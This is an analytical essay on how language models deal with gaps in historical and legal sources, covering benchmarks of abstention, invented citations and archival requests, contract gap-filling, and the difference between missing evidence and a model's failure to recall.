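The argument about the wall probably meets the first condition, because anyone who spent years in northern China would have had a fair chance of seeing or hearing about old fortifications.

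It does badly on the second. Polo died in 1324, before the Ming dynasty took power in 1368 and built most of the wall that tourists visit today. In his time only the remains of older walls stood, many of them earthen, and they had little military use because the Mongols ruled the land on both sides. Odoric of Pordenone, a friar who visited China in the 1320s, doesn't mention the wall either.

The third condition is also doubtful. Polo told his story to a romance writer, Rustichello of Pisa, while both were prisoners in Genoa. Their original manuscript is lost, and some of the roughly 150 that survive contain passages that others lack. A mention of the wall could have dropped out, though there is no sign that one did.

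Polo's omission of foot-binding is somewhat stronger evidence, because Odoric did describe the custom. A common reply is that Polo lived mostly among Mongols and other foreigners, who did not practise it.

There is also positive evidence that Polo was in China. He names three envoys from Persia with whom he left, and a Chinese document names the same three. That document doesn't mention Polo, but officials had little reason to list everyone who travelled with an embassy. Polo's descriptions of paper money and salt taxes also fit Chinese sources closely. Most specialists now accept that he went.

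If a real visitor to China was unlikely to mention the Great Wall, then by Bayes' rule its absence from Polo's book is only weak evidence that he never went. A model asked why Polo ignored the wall should point out that the famous wall was not there yet. But as with the number of magi, it could do so just by repeating what others have written.

### A history test without "unknown"

Seshat also supplied the questions for a large test of what models know about history. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), turned about 36,000 entries on some 600 societies into multiple-choice questions. A typical question is whether people in Late Bronze Age Yemen used the atlatl, a tool for throwing spears.

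There are four possible answers. "Present" and "absent" mean that evidence points to one or the other. "Inferred present" and "inferred absent" mean that direct evidence is sparse or lacking, and the researchers reasoned from indirect evidence.

Balanced accuracy, the main score, is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Guessing or always answering "present" would score 25%. The seven models scored from 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). One passage in the paper gives a range of 37.3–43.8%, which doesn't match the paper's table.

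A model that always chose "present" would have a plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, of 47%. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B scored below that, at 44.4% and 38.9%. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, got 53.2%.

None of the options is "unknown", although Seshat uses that label. Its online databank marks as unknown whether anyone wrote history at Erlitou, an early Chinese site. Hauser and colleagues used a subset of the data that has only the four values, so the unknown entries were apparently excluded. They also told the models to give an answer even if unsure. A model that correctly identified a lack of surviving evidence would have had no way to report it.

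Each prompt came with four worked examples, and some of these label silence in the sources inconsistently. The atlatl is "inferred absent" because warriors in Yemeni rock art don't seem to carry one, while a risk of death in Akkadian rituals is "absent" because a detailed source doesn't mention it. The same lack of evidence for a ruling elite at Jenne-jeno, an ancient town in Mali, helps support "absent" in one example and "inferred absent" in another.

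The published prompts also letter the answer options inconsistently. The general instructions define B as "absent" and D as "inferred absent", but the questions define B as "inferred present" and D as "absent". Some wrong answers may therefore reflect confusion about the labels rather than ignorance of history.

Hauser and colleagues don't report which answers the models confused with which, but they do show how often each model chose each answer. GPT-4o favoured the two inferred answers. Difficulty with inference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models reached only 57.6–63.2% even when scored on "present" and "absent" alone, where guessing would give 50%.

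The models did better on the distant past. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the years 8000–6000 BCE and 38.7% on the period since 1500 CE. Knowing general chronology may help with the oldest societies. In one worked example, the answer on written fiction for a society of about 7500 BCE is "absent", because cities developed thousands of years later. A model can work that out without knowing anything about that society.

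### Newer tests of historical knowledge

Stanford AIMS Lab's page lists only these seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Models have improved a lot since then. Every model tested in *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) scored at or above the 94th percentile of human candidates on the Polish school-leaving exam in history. The comparison is imperfect because candidates choose one of three essay topics, while the models answered all three.

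Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that models did much worse when they were unlikely to have seen the questions in training, when the questions covered global rather than Western history, and when they had to write an answer instead of picking one. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond leading models.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) used questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations to compare leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The models were competitive on historical reasoning, but far behind on factual questions and the meaning of terms when the historians could consult reference works. On a question that no surviving source answers, a model may therefore reason well about why a record is missing but be wrong about which records exist.

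Tests also rarely reward a model for saying that nobody knows the answer. Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues (2024), in *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage*, asked ten models 62 questions about the history of western France, such as when a particular village forge was founded. They used a range of grades from good to wrong, plus two for giving no answer, one with an explanation and one without. They had no separate grade for correctly stating that the records don't contain the answer. GPT-4 did best, with good answers 54.3% of the time.

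The problem becomes more serious when researchers use models to turn texts into data. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) had models extract details from reports of events. If a report gave no casualty count, the correct entry was "Not Available", but models sometimes invented one. Human experts who saw the models' suggestions adopted them about two-thirds of the time. If the experts missed an invented count, later users of the dataset could not tell that the report gave none.

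### Requests for documents that never existed

Archivists now deal with the results of such inventions. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross published an *Important notice* warning users of its archives that chatbots may give them made-up catalogue numbers, documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples of sources that don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

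The Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots generate 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions contain invented references. Sarah Falls, who leads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. They can look up a published book or a court case in catalogues meant to list such things, but an unpublished letter could be in a box that the catalogue describes only as "family correspondence, 1790–1830". The library plans to limit the time its staff spend on verification, and to ask people to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI.

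The ICRC notice goes further, claiming that chatbots always produce an answer, even when the sources are silent, because they "cannot indicate that no information exists". Taken literally, this is false, since models often abstained in AbstentionBench and other tests. Some models even decline when a researcher asks them to make something up, as Phi-4 did in a test described below.

But a weaker version of the claim is right. A chatbot that can't consult the ICRC's catalogue has no good basis for saying that a document isn't in the archives. It can justifiably reply, "I can't verify that reference, so please ask the archivists."

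According to the notice, failing to find a reference doesn't mean the ICRC is hiding something, because the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the reference.

### Assistants that search only what is online

Some archives now offer their own AI assistants, which retrieve documents and answer from them. This makes invented references less likely, but the assistant may answer as if its index covered the whole record. As of 2024, the European Parliament's assistant, Archibot, drew on about 75,000 checked files, or 5% of some 1.5 million, and used at most ten documents for an answer.

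The unread records are unlikely to be a random sample. Archives tend to digitise what they can afford to scan, what software can read and what people ask for. Clear printed minutes may go online long before damaged letters in difficult handwriting. An assistant could then find plenty about the officials who wrote the minutes and nothing about the people who wrote to them, and tell a user that no such letters exist even though the archive holds them.

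The assistant would do better to report, for example, that it found nothing in the digitised minutes from 1952 to 1994, and to point the user to the paper catalogue. To do this, it needs an explicit description of what its index covers, because CROWN-QA showed that models may not infer from a source's name that the source is partial.

Searching for a few relevant passages is also a poor way to establish that something is missing from the whole index. On questions involving statistics, a keyword search that passed its results to a model answered 54.7% correctly. *HistoRAG* (2026), an assistant for teaching with scanned local-history archives, answered 92.5% correctly because it sent these questions to a database that could count across all the entries. Establishing that no entry matches requires the same kind of complete check.

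*HistoRAG* answered 82.0% of the 350 test questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for a model without access to the archive. On questions that required connecting two volumes, its accuracy fell to 48.5%. The main results don't include a separate category for questions that the archive can't answer, such as those whose answers are only on unscanned pages, so they show the value of retrieval more clearly than the ability to recognize when the archive is silent.

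### Speculation about people whom archives omit

Historical records lack information about some people partly because of how others treated them. Slave traders kept accounts of the people they sold but rarely wrote down what those people thought or hoped. In 2008, the scholar Saidiya Hartman proposed "critical fabulation", a method that uses storytelling to explore what might have happened to them. The writer stays close to the surviving evidence and doesn't present the story as fact.

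In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models could help with this work. They argue that if historians accept only well-documented accounts, they again exclude the people whom the records left out. A model could read far more of an archive than one scholar can and propose several possibilities for each gap, which the scholar would then judge.

To test this, they used a collection of over 20,000 documents of Black writing and thought, from the early 1700s to modern times. They removed documents that had many sentences in the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, so that it couldn't rely on memorized text. They chose 156 little-known people from the remaining documents. Another model, o3, wrote a timeline for each person, usually with about six events. Experts checked a sample of 30 timelines and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct,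 though only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

Sui and colleagues then hid one event at a time and asked models to reconstruct it from its date range and the other events. An answer counted as correct if software rated its storyline similar enough to the original. They set the cut-off using the judgments of one history student.

GPT-5-chat had the best result, 59.7%, when given a prompt meant to encourage creative answers and a hint about the type of event. It scored 51.0% with the basic prompt and no hint, and most other models stayed below 50% throughout. Averaged across models, accuracy was 44.8% for events about a person's role, such as a job, but only 24.9% for thoughts and opinions. That is a serious weakness for this purpose, because the archive often leaves out the inner lives of people like these.

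Phi-4 often refused to invent an event under one prompt and scored as low as 4.9%. Most of the tests described so far would have given credit for refusing, but this one counted it as a failure, which is reasonable if a historian has openly asked for a conjecture.

The main limitation is that the collection records every event hidden from the models. The models also had information that a historian facing a real gap may lack, namely that something had happened and roughly when. A real gap has no original to compare with, so nobody can calculate how often the reconstructions are right. Even in this easier setting, the best model failed on about two events in five.

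Sui and colleagues therefore make a reasonable case for models as a source of ideas, but their results don't support treating any single reconstruction as probable. An honest reply could first state what the records contain and where they stop, then offer a few possibilities marked as speculation. That label has to stay with the text, because if someone copies only the story to a family-history website, the next reader may take it as fact and ask an archivist for the source document.

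## Legal texts, whose silence still calls for a decision

A judge usually has to decide a case even when no legal text covers the question, because one side or the other must win, while a historian who finds no record of a town physician can leave the matter open.

Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks down and the tenancy agreement doesn't mention repairs. A model that uses only the agreement can correctly answer that the repair isn't covered, but the tenant still wants to know who pays. In England, the landlord usually does, because the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 adds a duty to repair heating and hot water to most leases of under seven years.

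### What lawyers infer from silence

Many legal systems presume that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, while public bodies often need a legal power for what they do. In 1979, an English judge held that the police could tap the telephone of James Malone, an antiques dealer, because no law forbade it. Five years later, the European Court of Human Rights considered the same lack of rules and found that the tapping had violated Malone's right to privacy, because English law didn't set out clearly enough when the police could do it.

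Another inference, known as *expressio unius*, is that mentioning one thing excludes others. If a tenancy agreement allows "a cat or a caged bird", it probably doesn't allow a dog. This applies the closed-world assumption to a list, and it depends on coverage in the same way. "Pets such as a cat" only gives an example, so it excludes much less. The US Supreme Court accepts the inference only if the listed items are related closely enough to suggest that the drafters left the others out on purpose.

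Sometimes the drafters overlooked a situation, which lawyers call an omitted case (*casus omissus*). Courts often refuse to add what is missing. In 1926, the US Supreme Court refused to extend a tax to a way of selling opera tickets that Congress had apparently forgotten. Justice Brandeis explained that supplying omissions "transcends the judicial function".

A court may instead extend an existing rule by analogy, as Muslim jurists do with *qiyas*. Criminal law usually forbids this if it would harm the accused. In the 1890s, Germany's highest court refused to treat tapping electricity as theft because the criminal code covered only the taking of a "thing", so Parliament created a new offence in 1900. But in 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction of a dentist who had stopped his electricity meter. It held that electricity was a good that could be stolen, so in its view the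 Dutch code had no gap to fill. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether a text is silent even when they have the full text.

A court that finds no answer in the law can in theory declare a *non liquet*, meaning "it is not clear". The International Court of Justice came close in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, where it had no dispute between parties to decide. It could not conclude whether using the weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

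National courts seldom have this option. Under Article 4 of France's *Code civil* (2020), a judge who refuses to decide "on the pretext of the silence, obscurity or insufficiency of the law" can face prosecution for denial of justice. The 1804 edition, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), has the same wording. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules, so a French judge must decide the case without making law for everyone else.

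Other codes specify what a judge should turn to when legislation is silent. Under Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), the court applies customary law or, if there is none, the rule it would make as legislator, following established doctrine and case law. Louisiana's code, as given in Justia's *Absence of legislation or custom* (2021), requires the court to proceed by equity, which it explains as justice, reason and prevailing usages.

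These duties bind judges, not chatbots or lawyers giving advice, so an adviser can properly reply that the law is unsettled. But the person asking usually wants to know what a court would do. An adviser who replies that the statute does not address the question is therefore more helpful if they also explain what a court would turn to instead, such as a default rule or the closest analogy, and how firmly that settles the matter.

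### Contracts and privacy policies that leave points out

ContractNLI tests whether a model can recognize that a contract doesn't address a point, but not whether it can decide what follows legally. It pairs non-disclosure agreements with 17 statements, one of which is that the recipient may copy some of the confidential information. The model must label each statement as supported by the agreement, contradicted by it or not mentioned.

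*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the 123 agreements in the official test set. "Not mentioned" was the correct label for 903 of the 2,091 statements, or 43%. Accuracy ranged from 74.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6-Astra, by far the most expensive of the commercial models to run, scored 81.8%.

Models with similar total scores can make different mistakes. In a follow-up, four models labelled one statement from each of 93 agreements twelve times, with variations in how the request presented the other statements. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84.9% of the time when the agreement didn't mention the point and 66.0% when it contradicted the statement. For Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, the figures were 59.5% and 92.3%. Only 13 of the statements were contradicted, so the 66.0%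 and 92.3% figures are rough.

On 17 statements, Jev gave the same wrong label all twelve times. The agreement didn't mention the points in 13 of these statements, and Jev called eight of them contradicted and five supported. Reading silence as a "no" was also the main error in CROWN-QA. Asking again and taking the majority answer doesn't correct mistakes like these, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

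Models can also overlook a clause that is there. *ContractEval* (2025) measures how often they wrongly answer that a contract has "no related clause". It reports that proprietary models still led overall, but the best open models were catching up on either this measure or output quality. This error can do as much damage as inventing a clause. For example, a tenant wrongly told that a lease has no early-exit clause may pay months of unnecessary rent.

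The silence of a privacy policy takes more interpretation. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* collected 1,750 questions about 35 phone apps from people who had seen each app's store page but not its policy. Seven experts with legal training looked for answers in the policies, then examined why 573 of the questions had none. They used "silence" only for questions that other policies answer but this one does not, and "atypicality" for questions that no policy was likely to answer.

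Many of the 573 questions had simpler problems. Some were vague or incomprehensible, some had nothing to do with privacy ("will the app consume much space?"), and others were about things a privacy policy isn't meant to cover, such as whether the messaging app Viber had ever had a privacy breach. Among the clear questions that a policy could be expected to cover, 95.7% were silences and 4.3% were atypical, which works out to about 180 silences and eight atypical questions.

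If most policies state how long the company keeps data and one does not, the omission may be deliberate, so it is more informative than silence on a topic no policy covers. But it doesn't show that the company deletes the data promptly. A user could also easily read "The policy does not mention selling your data" as a promise not to sell it, which it isn't. Silence about retention may even break the law, because European rules that took effect in May 2018, just after the researchers collected these policies, require companies to disclose how long they keep personal data or how they decide that period.

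The study also trained a version of BERT to predict from the question alone whether the policy would answer it. It was right 81.2% of the time, compared with about 75% for calling every question answerable. A model may be able to tell from a question's wording that it is off topic, but it has to read the policy to tell whether the company left the point out.

### Predicting a term that the contract lacks

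When a contract has a gap, a court may supply the term the parties would have agreed on. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well readers can infer that term from the rest of the contract. They hid one clause of a real agreement, described a dispute the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes. In one dispute, a musician cancels a show after a fall, and the booking agency still wants its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency gets it unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.

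On three such contracts, ordinary readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%. Six language models averaged 88% on the same contracts and 87% on 119 recent contracts from company filings.

Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When the models received only the contract's title and the dispute, they were still right 68% of the time. In two of the three disputes they did no worse without the text, but in the musician's case their accuracy fell almost to chance. Among the 119 contracts, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or commercial default and 59.8% of the time when it didn't. This split is approximate because a model classified the clauses.

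All six models gave wrong answers on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a common default. One licence, for example, let its holder sublicense to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so agreement between models can come from a shared assumption about normal contracts rather than from the text.

Predicting the usual term is still useful, because the law would sometimes supply that term. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts treat such predictions as evidence that the other side can contest. They don't extend their claim to gaps that the parties left on purpose, or to points on which the parties would have disagreed. Someone had written every hidden passage, as in the experiment on little-known people in archives, so the remaining text may contain traces that a real gap would not leave. A careful reply would state that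 the contract doesn't cover the point, then give the term that similar contracts usually contain, marked as a prediction.

### When the right precedent is not on the list

Courts in common-law countries often fill a gap in the law by finding an earlier case. American judges commonly cite a case and add a few words in brackets about its holding, the point of law it decided. The CaseHOLD dataset removes those words and tests whether a model can pick the right holding from five. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

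In one altered item, a court declines to introduce a remedy "at this stage" merely because it looks better for the appellant in hindsight, and cites a case called *In re Bernal*. The options concern:

- **A:** suppression as a Fourth Amendment remedy
- **B:** remedies for prison conditions
- **C:** claims and remedies that someone failed to pursue in time
- **D:** a retroactive award of benefits
- **E:** the remedy when there is no evidence
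- **F:** none of these

Option C, the replacement, fits the passage well because both are about asking for a remedy too late. All six generative models (the kind that write text) chose it. Three of the four decision models, which return probabilities as Jev does, correctly chose F.

The passage alone doesn't prove C wrong. A reader has to know what *In re Bernal* decided, or notice that C doesn't fit the passage closely enough. The models knew many of the cases. On a sample of 406 items with the original five options, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time from the citation alone. But replacing all case names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' scores by at most 5.7 points, so they seem to have relied mainly on how well each holding fitted the passage, which works poorly when the best-fitting option is wrong.

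The table shows the results for all ten models, in percent. The first column of figures covers the 1,670 items without a correct holding, and the second covers the 3,644 items with one.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1 | 26.2 | 63.9 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0 | 9.5 | 73.6 |
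| pplx-decider v1.2 | 56.5 | 1.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8 | 9.5 | 58.2 |
| **Generative models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 | 78.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1 | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 | 62.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 | 50.1 |

Jev was the most cautious, but it abstained on about a quarter of the items that did have a correct holding (about 950, compared with about 150 for Gemini). Its advantage over Gemini nearly disappears when wrong choices on those items are also counted. Demir's percentages imply that Jev gave a wrong holding on about 18% of all items and Gemini on about 19%.

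Jev wasn't cautious on every legal task, however. In ContractNLI, a slightly earlier version often gave an answer when the agreement didn't contain one.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

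Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. A wrong citation can reach a court and lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review takes some of a lawyer's time. When a wrong citation was counted as five times as bad, some combination of the two models beat either one alone for every pair tested. When it was counted as ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs sent over half the items to a person. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio. Stronger models might do better, since most of the generative models tested were small or cheap, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none.

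The test measures whether a model can tell that the right holding is missing from a list, which is narrower than recognizing that the law is silent. For every altered item, a relevant case existed and the court had cited it, but the list omitted its holding. The answer "None of these" therefore covers only the five options, and a lawyer who gets it should search the rest of the case law before concluding that no court has decided the point.

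### Cases that do not exist

Models also invent legal authority to support their answers. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 200,000 queries to each of four models. Some questions were simple, such as who wrote the opinion, and others asked for a quotation or whether two cases agreed. On questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

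The models did best when asked whether a case was real, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case. The main experiment used only real cases, so "yes" was always correct. A separate test with fake cases revealed the tendency. The models rarely abstained. Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as free of hallucination, so a model that declined every question would have had a perfect score.

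These rates come from four models that are now obsolete, but later measurements still show the problem. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents. The makers of some of these tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Retrieval had helped, but a system can still attribute the wrong claim to a real case.

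Demir cites two other results. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. When Li Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for a legal argument, most wrote one anyway. That experiment is closer to real silence than a question about an existing case, because the right response was to report that there was nothing to argue.

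By October 19, 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't measure how often models fabricate, because they also depend on how many people use AI for legal work and how carefully courts check. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, an error that checking whether the authority exists would not catch.

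### Judging answers by their legal warrant

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a stricter standard than checking that citations are real. A legal claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the place and facts at issue, is current and has as much authority as the answer claims for it. A separate score covers what the model does with the claims it can support. The model may answer, narrow the question, ask for facts, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and often it should do several of these.

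Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer "Yes, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" is wrong. It cites a real rule on the right topic, but the next part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. "I cannot provide legal advice, please consult a lawyer" makes no false claim, but it also fails because it withholds a deadline that the rules plainly state. A good answer gives the 60-day period and explains why the ordinary 30 days doesn't apply. "Yes" would have been acceptable if the opponent had been a private company.

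In another question, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim, but doesn't say where they live. "You generally have 30 days" fails because no single rule covers every jurisdiction, and "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" fails because some help was possible. The approved reply offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they told the landlord about the problem.

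*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that details like these are often missing when people have no lawyer. It cites a finding by Yang and colleagues (2025) that models assumed the omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. People without lawyers are also the least able to check the result. A refusal hurts them more, too, because many can't get the answer elsewhere. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a survey in which low-income Americans received too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

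The closest example to a silent text is a question about bankruptcy appeals. Rule 8002 sets the deadline, and the user asks whether it is "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to excuse a late appeal. The rule alone doesn't settle this. A model that replies "Yes, a late appeal is barred" adds an answer the rule doesn't contain, and one that replies "bankruptcy deadlines are technical, I cannot help" gives the user no useful information. The approved reply states what the rule covers, then explains that the answer depends on the governing statute and on decisions of the appeals court for that region.

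The proposal has separate labels for two kinds of silence. "No address" means that a source covers the topic but doesn't address the claim. "Unsettled" means that valid sources conflict or that no controlling source resolves the issue. A model that finds the rule silent has grounds only for the first label. It would overclaim if it told the user that the law itself is unsettled.

So far the evidence for this approach is a small demonstration. Taranukhin and Shwartz chose six questions and wrote three answers to each: a standard rule, a refusal and a carefully limited reply. They labelled the answers themselves, and judged the standard rule adequate for one question, the refusal for none and the limited reply for all six. They designed the questions to produce such differences, so the results show that the labels can separate these kinds of answer, but don't measure how often real models fail.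 They suggest testing outputs from several public systems next, with two people labelling each answer.

A set of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work. Experts will disagree about contested law, and the proposal is to record the disagreement and credit a model for reporting it. Labelling the law as unsettled will probably be hardest, because annotators work from a fixed collection of sources, and a controlling decision outside that collection would make their label wrong.

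## Telling missing evidence from the model's own ignorance

An annotator who labels a point of law as unsettled has at least searched a collection of sources, whereas a model answering from memory has only what it can recall. Suppose someone asks who was physician to a certain small town in 1348, and the model can't recall any name with confidence. Perhaps no surviving document names the physician. Or a local history society may have printed the name in a 1911 booklet that was missing from the training data, or that the model saw once in training and didn't retain. "No record gives the name" is true only in the first case, but the failure to recall a name looks the same in both.

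### What a failure to recall can show

Failing to recall an answer is some evidence that no source gives one, just as a diary's silence is some evidence that Anna Berg didn't sail. Let $s$ be the probability that the sources are silent, judged before trying to recall anything, and let $r$ be the probability that the model would recall the answer if a source gave it. Assume that the model doesn't invent an answer when there is none. Then

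$$P(\text{silent} \mid \text{no recall}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-r)}.$$

Take $s = 0.5$. Genesis is among the most copied and quoted texts in the world, so $r$ might be 0.99 for a name in Genesis, and the result is 99%. For a name in the 1911 booklet, $r$ might be 0.05, and the result is 51%, barely above the starting 50%. A model therefore has good reason to say from memory that Genesis doesn't name Noah's wife, but it has almost no grounds for saying the same of the town's records.

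The values of $r$ here are only illustrations. A real model would have to estimate its chance of recall from how much people have written about the subject, and it could easily get this wrong. Questions about gaps in the record also tend to concern obscure people and places, where $r$ is low and failing to recall a source is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Better grounds for saying that the sources are silent

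A model may have learned from experts that a matter is unknown. This is much better evidence than the model's failure to recall an answer, because someone who knew the sources looked and reported the gap. But it covers only gaps that someone has written about, and it can go out of date. Historians used to write that the remains of Richard III of England were lost. Archaeologists found them under a car park in Leicester in 2012, so a model that repeats the older books is wrong to say that their location is unknown. Models can also invent an expert consensus, as they sometimes did in Chao's test of Christian questions.

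The more thorough a search is, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) needed thousands of phrases that refer to nothing, so they made up candidates and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then checked a subset with a web search, which flagged 4.6% of that subset as existing. Few users' searches cover anywhere near 3.4 billion documents, and a question about a physician is harder to search for than an exact phrase, because a document could name him without using any of the words in the question.

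A model has the strongest grounds for saying that evidence is missing when it has read the whole source set. If the town's complete account book is in its input, it can state that the book doesn't name a physician, provided it reads carefully and notices anything the entries imply. It still can't tell from the account book what the booklet or other archives contain. Having trained on a text doesn't give a model the same grounds, because it can't go back to its training data and check.

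Without any of these grounds, the model can still give a useful reply that is true whether or not the booklet exists, such as "I don't know of any source that names him, but local histories might."

### Questions that nobody can answer

To test whether models recognize unanswerable questions, researchers in 2023 collected questions that no amount of reading would settle. For SelfAware, Yin and colleagues took 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all considered unanswerable. Amayuelas and colleagues had crowd workers write 3,437 questions for a larger set, Known-Unknown Questions. The table gives the kinds of question in each set, with the SelfAware shares taken from a sample of 100 questions.

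| Test | Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would prefer outer space or the deep sea |
| SelfAware | No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| SelfAware | Philosophical | 23% | How God came from nothing |
| SelfAware | Imagination | 15% | The fastest transport in 2050 |
| SelfAware | Too many variables | 10% | How long savings last at "3 or 5" dollars a week |
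| Known-Unknown | Controversial | 19.7% | How to describe happiness |
| Known-Unknown | Future | 19.2% | The best stock of the next ten years |
| Known-Unknown | Ambiguous | 16.8% | The exact weight of a watermelon |
| Known-Unknown | Counterfactual | 16.5% | What if the US had lost its war of independence |
| Known-Unknown | False assumption | 15.1% | The next Olympic host if Detroit had not won |
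| Known-Unknown | Unsolved problem | 12.7% | Whether one theory of physics can explain everything |

Very few of these resemble the question about the physician. The closest are the unsolved problems, including some from history, and the questions without a scientific consensus.

Both tests mix in answerable questions from trivia and reading datasets, and use F1 to score how well models spot the unanswerable ones. On SelfAware, GPT-4 scored 75.5, and two volunteers averaged 84.9 on 100 questions in half an hour. Calling every question unanswerable would score about 47. The volunteers' score is rather low for questions on which three annotators had agreed, so some of the labels are probably a matter of opinion. On Known-Unknown Questions, GPT-4 scored 76.2, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7, and the best Llama 2 model not trained for the task scored 74.2. Models have since improved on such questions. In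 AbstentionBench, models from 2025 did well when nobody knew the answer and much worse on the other kinds of question.

A model can often recognize unanswerable questions by their wording. Phrases such as "in 2050", "in 10 years" and "what would happen if" signal that a question has no known answer, and so does almost any question about happiness or God. Both teams used software to pick answerable questions with similar meanings, but those questions are still recognizable as trivia.

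The effect of training on Known-Unknown Questions also suggests that models rely on a question's wording. One 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score rose from 54.5 to 78.8, and performance improved with only about 256 to 512 training examples. A few hundred examples can teach a model what unanswerable questions sound like and that it may decline to answer them, but they can't teach it what humanity has and hasn't found out.

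### Working out that nothing fits

Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *UAQFact*, removed most of this cue by generating both kinds of question from the same templates. They drew facts from Wikidata, a public database, and filled 864 templates to make 13,970 questions in English and Chinese, half of them unanswerable. There are three types:

- **Intersection:** Who edited the *Enneads* and also acted in *The Sixth Sense*? Nobody did, but someone did edit the newspaper *Die Rote Fahne* and appear in the film *The Eternal Jew*.
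- **Time:** Which city was Erfurt twinned with from 1957 to 1962? According to Wikidata, its first twinning began in 1971, so the same question about 1971 to 1976 has an answer.
- **Dilemma:** Did Segestes belong to the Mohawk or the Khamti people? Neither, since he belonged to the Cherusci, whom the answerable version includes as an option.

Tan and colleagues also used separate multiple-choice questions to test whether the models knew the underlying facts, such as which tribe Segestes belonged to. The table shows the English results, in percent.

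| Model | Refused when there was no answer | Refused when there was one | Passed the test of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 22.4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1 | 42.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.5 | 12.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.1 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 73.1 |

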